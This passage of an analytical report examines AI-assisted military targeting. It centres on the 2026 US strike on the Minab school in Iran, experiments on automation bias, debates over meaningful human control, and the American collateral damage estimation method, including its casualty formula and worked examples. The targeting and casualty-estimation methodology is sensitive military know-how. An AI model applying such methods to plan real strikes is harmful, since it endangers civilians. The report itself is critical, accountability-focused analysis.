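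Fusion software can make this worse by counting copies of one report as separate evidence. Suppose that a vehicle is equally likely to be a tank or a tractor, and that an observer who identifies either one correctly 80 percent of the time reports a tank. The probability of a tank is now 80 percent. Two more independent, equally accurate observers who agree would raise it to 98 percent. If the first observer's report arrives three times by different routes and the software treats the copies as separate sightings, it will also show 98 percent, even though the correct figure is still 80 percent.

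Engineers can reduce the danger by attaching the origin and date of the evidence to every report, so that software can recognize copies. They can also use a fusion method called covariance intersection, which does not assume that reports are independent, but gains less from combining them when they are. Neither remedy is easy to apply across several intelligence agencies, which often hide their sources to protect them.

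In 1999, long before armies had AI, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency (The New York Times, 2026). Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, so they approved it without checking it independently. The airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin".

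Information also becomes less reliable with age. If 2 percent of the buildings on a list change use each year, about 13 percent will have changed after seven years. The real rate is unknown and surely varies from place to place, but an entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it can become false without anyone making a mistake, and later systems may then copy the outdated entry exactly.

### The strike on the Minab school

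On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. AP calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The school belonged to a network with ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Some pupils were children of officers at the neighboring base, and others came from local families, many from the Baluch minority.

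The building was once part of that base, an IRGC naval compound. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and colored the walls blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* dates the barrier to mid-2015 at the latest. The school also had a website with dozens of photos of its pupils, and a local business listing showed its "Girls School" sign. A satellite image from December 2025 appears to show people gathered in the schoolyard.

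On the morning of the strike, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Teachers in Minab started telephoning parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father, told The Washington Post that he arrived at around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. The two accounts differ by more than half an hour. Karyanipak's sons, aged seven and eight, both died.

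Video from that day shows a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines, hitting a building near the school. Eight munitions experts identified the missile for the Post, and four of the five whom Reuters consulted agreed. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school itself. AP could not confirm that number.

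The missiles probably hit the places someone had chosen. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters, covering the school and at least six buildings in the compound, and no other strikes within 5 kilometers over the next two days. The mistake seems to have been putting the school on the target list, so more accurate missiles would not have saved the children.

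The number of deaths remains disputed. By the end of the first day, doctors at the hospital had counted at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably too low. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Other Iranian officials put the total at at least 175 people, and Iranian state media have reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults.

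The best-documented count, by Airwars (2026), is lower, with at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. According to AP, the group spent months identifying the 157 by name. They were 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168, and the UN mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. If Airwars identified the victims correctly, state media's figure of 14 adults is too low. However, independent researchers could not visit the site, and Iran has published no list of names.

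### Why the old label survived

At least one American analyst had noticed that the building was no longer military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

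The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war, was probably responsible for updating the entry. According to the Times, the DIA's data labeled the school as a military target when it reached Central Command, whose officers then used the data to create the coordinates. Accounts of the label vary. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same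 area.

Central Command's officers were supposed to check what they received. When DIA data is old, intelligence staff should compare it with newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone began vetting in this case.

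Staff may also have had explicit warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's software for developing targets repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that senior commanders knowingly bypassed the alerts for the sake of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes their account.

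If they are right, better connections between databases might not have been enough. A link to the 2019 note would have shown the staff that this building was a school, and a general warning that the data was old would have given them reason to look again. That would have been easy, since the murals were visible from space and the school was on the internet. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) therefore argues that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions.

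The number of targets may explain why nobody looked. Planners added hundreds of locations to the target list in the last weeks before the war. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts, and three others said that older targets may not have been reviewed again. The DIA had also given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

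The cross-checks in this case seem to have been copies of the same database entry. The building's label went from the DIA's database to Central Command's coordinates and, if the later accounts of the inquiry are right, into Maven's recommendations, so anyone who compared them would have found that they agreed. The analyst's note, recent satellite images and the school's own website did not depend on the old entry and could have exposed the mistake.

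### How much AI contributed

Military investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. In one of the first accounts of the investigation, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described a common human error. Albergotti's sources agreed. A former senior defense official told the Post that the facility had probably been on a target list for years.

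Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared old and new images or searched the internet. A program could plausibly have done this if someone had asked it to, but that does not show what the software in use that day was doing. Image-comparison programs were available, though human reviewers normally ran them only after noticing something odd, and a reviewer with an old picture had little reason to run them.

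However, Maven did propose targets for the campaign, and the school may have been among them. Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear but cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list. A building can be on both a decades-old list and Maven's if Maven used the old records.

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that military records still labeled the school as an IRGC facility, citing people involved in the internal review. Maven then recommended attacking the school on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

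CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the American reporting, lists overreliance on AI as a cause of the strike on an Iranian primary school, alongside flawed intelligence and out-of-date images. It adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

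That expectation could be dangerous even if the software itself made no error. Staff who believe that a program checks for old data will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data is current, even if the program performs no such check. They would then check the data less than they would with a plain list, where nobody expects warnings.

This is hard to reconcile fully with CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings. The alerts may have been in a different program from the one the staff trusted, or the people who saw them may not have been those who relied on Maven. The sources may also have their own interests, since officers who approved the target have a reason to blame software and Palantir has a reason to blame the data.

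The building became a school years before the war and people failed to correct the entry, so AI did not cause the wrong label. An army without AI could have made the same mistake, as the Belgrade bombing shows. But AI may have reduced the chance of catching the error in time. Defense One concludes from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment. Lawfare warns that AI spreads the results of bad data with unprecedented speed and scale.

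This reading of the evidence is reasonable, but nobody can yet say how large the effect was. Slower human reviews had already missed the change several times since 2019. To show that Maven made the difference, investigators would need to establish who looked at this building in the final days before the strike, for how long, and whether they would have checked more carefully without Maven's recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October 2026 that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which the software informed a human decision and did not order or carry out the attack.

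Some targeting experts want more AI because of the strike. They told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would add a source independent of the military's database, which the reviews of the Minab school lacked. But it would also produce false alarms, and an enemy could invent a school on a public map to protect a missile store. Above all, a commander in a hurry could ignore the alerts.

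### The unpublished inquiry

The US military knew early on that it was probably responsible. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two of the three stages of damage assessment within a week of the strike, and that these stages indicated the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered this review, an omission the sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

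A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon had appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate and that this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official said the process had been delayed since then because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination. The sources told CNN that Central Command had allowed only a few officers to see the interviews, even though the lessons could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

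In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Reuters had not been able to establish whether the IRGC was still using the base. President Trump at first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

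On July 13, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings and a plan to prevent a repetition, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On July 24, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking about the preselected target lists and mentioning the analyst's concern from 2019. By comparison, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described its mistakes within a month.

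On October 13, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to state by October 26 when the public would see the report. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November 3 midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published the findings or announced a release date.

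## What human approval amounts to

On March 11, 2026, early in the war with Iran, Admiral Cooper wrote on X that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. He added that AI could finish in seconds processes that used to take hours or days. Both statements can be true, because a human makes the final decision whether an officer studies a building for an hour or glances at a label and clicks.

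### What the reviewer sees

Software usually presents a nomination as a nearly finished proposal. A Maven user, for example, sees a box around the object and a ranked list of forces that could attack it. To judge the proposal, the user also needs to know when the sensor took the picture, why the software labeled the object as it did, who else uses the place and whether there is any contrary evidence. Some of this information may take a few clicks to find, and some may not be in the system.

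In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, software scanning satellite images flags twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. One is a disused community center where unmarked trucks come and go. A reviewer who reads the alert learns that the traffic is unusual, but not whether the trucks carry weapons or flour, or how many other buildings in the area had new traffic for harmless reasons.

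Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that approving such a proposal isn't a real legal judgment. Villar distinguishes control, which includes the power to intervene in time, from judgment, which means assessing a particular target in its circumstances. To decide whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, for example, a reviewer has to know what that person is doing now. Software that picks out people with similar data produces a target profile without that context, so whoever approves the profile has control but can't exercise judgment. Villar doesn't object to software that only displays information and leaves a person to work out what is a lawful target.

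The argument is strongest when the reviewer sees only the profile. If an analyst can open the video or intercepted call behind a recommendation, as users of the Israeli system reportedly could, much of the context may still be available. Whether the analyst looks at it depends largely on how much time they have.

### How long a review can take

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds for each target. Twenty teams sharing the work would have had about 29 minutes for each. The campaign's later average of about 340 targets a day allows more time:

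| Teams working around the clock | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 340 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | about 85 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | about 7 hours |

The calculation changes again if some targets were prepared before the war. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 were, and each needs only a ten-minute check that nothing has changed. Those checks take 133 of the 480 hours that twenty teams can work in a day, which leaves 347 hours for the 200 new targets, or about an hour and three quarters each.

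So a high daily rate doesn't prove haste. But ten minutes may be far too little time to review an old target if its file is wrong, and the Minab school had probably been on a target list for years.

The Pentagon's own figures don't show what human approval amounts to. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also wrote that synchronizing targeting in the region takes hours instead of weeks. These figures seem to describe different parts of the process, and the statement doesn't give the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target.

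Target preparation can get faster without reducing the time people spend on judgment. Stanley describes analysts who used to swivel between eight disconnected screens. Suppose that preparing a target took them three and a half hours of gathering data and half an hour of judging it. Software that gathers the data instantly would make the process eight times as fast and leave the half hour intact. To produce even more targets, a command would have to add reviewers or spend less time judging each one.

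AI planning aids raise a similar problem. In the US Air Force exercise that Breaking Defense covered, AI tools wrote ten plans in seconds, but someone still had to find the bad ones. If an officer needs five minutes to check a plan, checking ten takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as human staff spent writing theirs. The exercise was close to real military planning, but it measured how quickly plans were written, not how well officers catch bad ones.

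### Experiments on trusting a machine

Automation bias can take two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. This may have happened to the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old data.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested errors of commission on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After answering, most received a suggestion from a supposed AI program or human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether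 they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People were more likely to switch when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. Their trust also depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could do more harm than good, although the experiment didn't test one.

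In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could find the right answer by using the guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI, knowledge of it and skill at the task.

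Skill may still explain some of the gap. In the practice rounds, where guessing would give about 50 percent, the civilians scored 52 percent and the cadets 77 percent. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice. The cadets also changed their answers less often, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. But they did respond to the adviser's quality, switching in 8.5 percent of cases when it had supposedly been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it hadn't, while the civilians' rate hardly changed.

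Both groups made the opposite error much more often. The cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44 percent of all trials in this part of the analysis and followed wrong advice in 4 percent. The civilians' figures were 45 and 9 percent. Some participants may have been sure of their first answer, so the result doesn't prove that they distrusted AI. Still, an officer who ignores a correct warning that a building is a school makes the same kind of error, so too little trust in software can also lead to civilian deaths.

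The aircraft task resembles one small part of targeting, which is recognizing a vehicle by its shape within seconds. It involved no intelligence files, no commander waiting for an answer, and no risk that anyone would die. The cadets also had little of the experience of the officers who approve strikes. The results are probably too reassuring, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer reviewing a nomination usually sees the machine's answer first.

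The two studies in Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* came closer to the moral stakes of a real strike. Participants in a simulated drone operation saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in most cases.

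Random advice contains no information, so following it lowers the accuracy of anyone who does better than chance. Suppose someone is right 70 percent of the time, the robot disagrees half the time, and the person gives way in 60 percent of those disagreements. Their accuracy falls to 58 percent. In real targeting, an analyst could often replay the video, and would eventually notice that an adviser was right only by luck. The result is most relevant to reviewers who have nothing else to go on, such as those who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender.

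An older experiment shows how an AI's advice can lead people to suspect someone they otherwise wouldn't. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, half of the participants looked at scanning results for a group of people and tried to pick out the terrorist. Almost none of them chose person C. The other half saw the same results but also learned that an AI had identified C, and 35 percent of them chose C. All of those who chose C said they trusted the AI, and several thought it couldn't make mistakes. Intelligence analysts have training that these participants lacked, and AI errors are now much better known.

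Asking people whether they rely on a machine may not reveal much. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared a robot adviser with a human one. No participant with the robot mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, for instance that fewer people would die. These may well have been their real reasons, but someone swayed by the robot could have given the same ones.

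Making the software more accurate can make the reviewer less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 nominations and a wary reviewer catches 80, so 20 lead to wrong strikes. A better program makes only 20 mistakes, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches four, so 16 lead to wrong strikes. Cutting the program's mistakes by 80% has reduced wrong strikes by only 20%.

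### Meaningful human control

Many critics of military AI want approval to meet the standard of meaningful human control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the presence of civilians is a reason to hold fire, the system should hold fire when civilians are present. Here "system" includes the people and procedures as well as the software.

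The second condition, tracing, is that someone can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can do and recognize their moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose a program labels a vehicle at the edge of a village as a tank. An officer who knows the program's weaknesses opens the drone video, sees that the vehicle is a tractor pulling a plow, and rejects the nomination. This refusal seems to meet both conditions, because a fact that ought to stop the attack did stop it, and an informed person made the decision. The reason for the refusal matters, because an officer who rejects every tenth nomination to look careful might spare the same tractor but would also have spared a tank in its place.

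Now suppose the officer has 86 seconds, no video and forty more nominations waiting, and approves the strike. She would have approved it whether the target was a tank or a tractor, so her approval makes the system no more responsive to the difference than the software alone. It is also doubtful that she meets the tracing condition if she doesn't know how often the software confuses tanks and tractors. However, a general who knew the error rate and set the pace anyway could meet that condition, even though someone else approved the strike.

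Under a standing order, nobody approves each strike. For instance, a commander might order a battery to fire automatically for the next hour at any launcher that fires rockets from a certain stretch of desert. If the commander has good evidence that the desert is empty of civilians and understands how the radar locates launchers, this order may meet both conditions better than the rushed approval. The order fails the tracking condition if a family drives up to a launcher and neither the radar nor anyone watching can stop the attack.

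On this account, human approval of each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. This is an advantage over definitions based only on whether a person pressed the button. But the account leaves open how reliably the system must respond to the right reasons and how much the responsible person must understand. For example, a system that notices civilians 95 percent of the time responds to their presence fairly well but still misses them in one case out of twenty.

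Paul Lushenko, who has studied American soldiers' trust in AI, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that both meaningful human control and the official American wording about appropriate judgment are open to interpretation. Armed forces can exploit this vagueness. Another expert, Tsotniashvili, said that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." The argument that designers can build the checks into the weapon itself complicates matters further. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, held that developers are responsible for what their AI systems do. This fits the tracing condition, under which responsibility can be traced to a programmer as well as an officer.

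### The September hearing and the dispute over Iran

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on September 16, 2026. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes experts as divided over whether existing law can deal with military AI. It lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

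Two of these organizations had set out their views in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to armed forces rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further and calls on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. If human approval could be made meaningful, a lack of human control would be a weaker reason for that demand, but the statement also objects to the speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks.

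Nobody on the witness list represented the Pentagon or its suppliers, and officials made their case elsewhere. In May, Stanley told the House subcommittee that Maven's engineers had worked alongside troops to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes a procedure around the software in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander decides. It adds that Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority for approving targets and accepting risk. David Deptula, the main planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that AI supporting the kill chain is critically different from AI controlling it, and that what matters is whether commanders keep appropriate judgment over the use of force.

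A lawyer and a commander can stop a bad nomination, as the defenders say, and a rule requiring them to look at it is worth having. But several people reviewing the same file may all miss the same mistake. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety audits, argues in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Is Learning to Spy for the US Military* that there is little reason to expect people checking a language model's work to catch every error. This is especially true when the model draws on far more data than they could read. Just Security lists overreliance on AI and a faster tempo as separate dangers to civilians, but each can make the other worse, since a reviewer with less time has more reason to trust the machine.

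Congress was poorly placed to judge which side was right. According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, the leaders of the House defense committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. Senator Mark Kelly and other lawmakers pressed defense officials to be more open.

People probably did formally approve the strikes in Iran, and some of them probably exercised real judgment. The strike on the Minab school shows that the procedure could fail badly. That failure doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the rest of the 13,000 targets, and the small number of known errors may be misleading because many errors come to light only if someone investigates. Better evidence would include how long each reviewer had a file open, which underlying records they looked at and how many nominated targets they rejected.

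### Making approval more meaningful

The simplest remedy is to give reviewers more time. If every target needed two hours, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or 250 teams each working an eight-hour shift. A command without that many qualified people would have to attack fewer targets. For a barracks that has stood in the same place for twenty years, waiting a day might do little harm. But a mobile missile launcher might move or fire during those two hours, and its missiles could kill civilians too. More time also doesn't help a reviewer who spends it rereading the same mistaken file.

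Software could instead show its uncertainty, for example by replacing the label "tank" with "tank 70 percent, farm vehicle 25 percent, other 5 percent". The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that some officers would use such figures well. But the figures have to be accurate. The Air Force's experimental program, which had 90 percent confidence but 25 percent accuracy, would have misled a careful officer more than a careless one. Checking the figures means finding out what past targets were, which takes analysts away from current work. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

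The same review found that the most effective measures make people engage critically with a program's output and verify it independently. A command could require at least one piece of evidence that the software did not use, or have the reviewer record a judgment from the raw video before seeing the software's label. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that an independent check stops 80 of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones. The check would reduce wrong strikes from 100 to 20 but also prevent 45 strikes on military targets. It would also take analysts' time, and some genuine targets would have no second source. A commander who expects the missed targets to kill people soon will find these losses much harder to accept than one who is attacking empty warehouses.

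Commands could measure how often reviewers reject the software's nominations, but that rate means little without the software's error rate. Rejecting 1 percent of nominations would be reassuring if the software were wrong 1 percent of the time, but alarming if it were wrong 20 percent of the time. A rejection quota would only encourage officers to reject good targets at random.

Planting false nominations among the real ones would be more informative, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons to test the people watching the scanners. If a reviewer rejects 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the command can estimate that the reviewer catches roughly 80 percent of mistakes of that kind. Regular planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when the software is usually right. But the tests would take up review time during a war, and unlike airport tests, they could lead to an actual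 strike. If a reviewer approves a planted nomination and the system fails to remove it, someone may fire at a real place that the testers chose because it was harmless.

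## Weighing civilian harm by software

Before a planned strike, staff usually estimate how many civilians it would kill or injure. The estimate depends on the weapon, the construction of nearby buildings and how many people are likely to be inside at that hour. Much of this work is arithmetic, and software already does some of it. A commander must then judge whether the attack is worth the predicted harm. People disagree much more sharply about letting software make that judgment than about using it for the estimate.

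### How the estimate works

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Pentagon has since updated, sets out the American method for estimating civilian harm. An analyst first draws a danger area around the target. At its edge, someone standing unprotected in the open would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If the area contains no civilians or civilian buildings, the estimate is low and the analysis ends. Otherwise, the analyst looks for ways to shrink the area. For example, a delayed fuze can make a bomb explode underground, where the earth absorbs the fragments.

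If this doesn't clear the area of civilians, the analyst estimates the casualties for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events, and for homes, schools, shops and other buildings. The casualty factor is 0.25 for people indoors in the outer half of the danger area and 1 for people closer in or outdoors.

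Suppose a four-story apartment block next to the target measures 60 by 40 feet, so it has 9,600 square feet of floor, half of it in the outer part of the danger area. If the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day and five at night, the casualty estimate is 4.8 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.4 by day, which the analyst rounds up to three, and 4.8 × 5 × 0.25 = 6 at night. A commander with authority for up to three casualties would receive the plan marked "Day attack only".

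The method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians, weapons that malfunction, and explosions that the strike sets off in stored fuel or ammunition. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warns that casualty analysis is "not an exact science" and adds in a footnote that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. The formula can't catch that mistake because it counts only people in neighboring buildings and in targets that also have a civilian use. If a database lists a school as purely military, as one did at Minab, the estimate leaves out the pupils inside.

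Software can already measure distances, draw danger areas and do the calculations, but American analysts still learn to do this with a worksheet. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) allots one hour to automated software, after the final exams. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands teach the same course.

AI is now helping with the harder task of working out who is in an area. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on a prototype assistant that analyzes data about civilians there. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut assessment time by 97 percent. The Intercept gives no figure for the accuracy of the faster assessments.

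### From prediction to judgment

Proportionality, the legal test of whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, requires a judgment as well as an estimate of deaths. Two commanders can agree that an attack on a command post will probably kill six residents and still disagree about whether it is worth it. Counting the dead afterwards would test the estimate without settling their disagreement. French doctrine also separates the two steps. CICDE (2014), from the French military's doctrine center, treats the estimate as an aid to a decision-maker, who weighs the risk against the expected advantage.

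Many lawyers think that no program can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, argues that this weighing depends on context and can't be quantified, and that algorithms struggle with it in ways that aren't apparent to their users. For example, destroying a bridge may be vital on the night an armored column is due to cross it and nearly pointless a week later, although the bridge, the bomb and the houses beside it are the same. An officer could enter the new situation into the program only if its designers had foreseen that this kind of fact would matter.

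Civilian lives and military advantage also have no common unit, so a program would need an exchange rate between them. In the earlier example of two missiles, the penalty per expected death was that rate, and the staff could not have used sensor data or a database to decide how high to set it.

The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide. Developers could train a program on past decisions to predict this, but those decisions may include strikes that commanders should not have approved. If an army had approved reckless strikes for years, a program trained on its records would classify similar strikes as reasonable.

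These objections are weaker in extreme cases. Killing 200 civilians to destroy one truck is excessive even without a common unit for civilian harm and military gain, and a program could usefully block such a strike. The objections are much stronger where reasonable commanders would disagree, because the program's answer would depend on an exchange rate that somebody chose in advance, without knowing about the bridge or houses involved. Human commanders have no agreed rate either, but they can at least look at the particular case and change their minds.

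### Limits set in advance

Supporters of automation can reply that commanders have long used preset thresholds for civilian casualties, and that software would apply them more consistently. The United States used the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed approval from a higher authority. In principle, a strike below that number still had to be proportionate.

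Defense Daily traces the idea of preset limits on civilian harm to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell at the time, recalled that a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the attack because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. By this account, Central Command later held a conference to set limits in advance, so that such doubts could not stop a strike that fell below them.

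The limit on expected civilian deaths was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. It also varied with the target's importance. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. He recalled asking General Lloyd Austin for permission to exceed the limit during the war against the Islamic State, and said Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". Those requests may all have been sound, but an approval step that never stops a strike gives civilians little protection.

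The Pentagon dropped the cutoff values in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign, argued that a limit of zero is much stricter than the law requires and prolongs wars, and that this gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower limits lead to fewer civilian deaths. Both could be right, since a low limit might save people near the targets while leaving others under the Islamic State for longer.

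Software would apply a limit on civilian harm consistently, unaffected by fatigue or a desire to please a general. This is an advantage if the limit is a good one. But software would apply a limit that is too high just as consistently, and an officer who would have objected to a particular strike may never look at it closely.

The best-known recent example is Israel's use of the Lavender software. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, drawing on +972 Magazine, reports that officers had permission to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative Lavender flagged. The Israeli military told the Guardian that its procedures require assessing the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, not by category, and that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. The two accounts conflict on whether a general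 allowance existed, although an army can require individual assessments while its officers in practice apply a fixed limit on civilian deaths.

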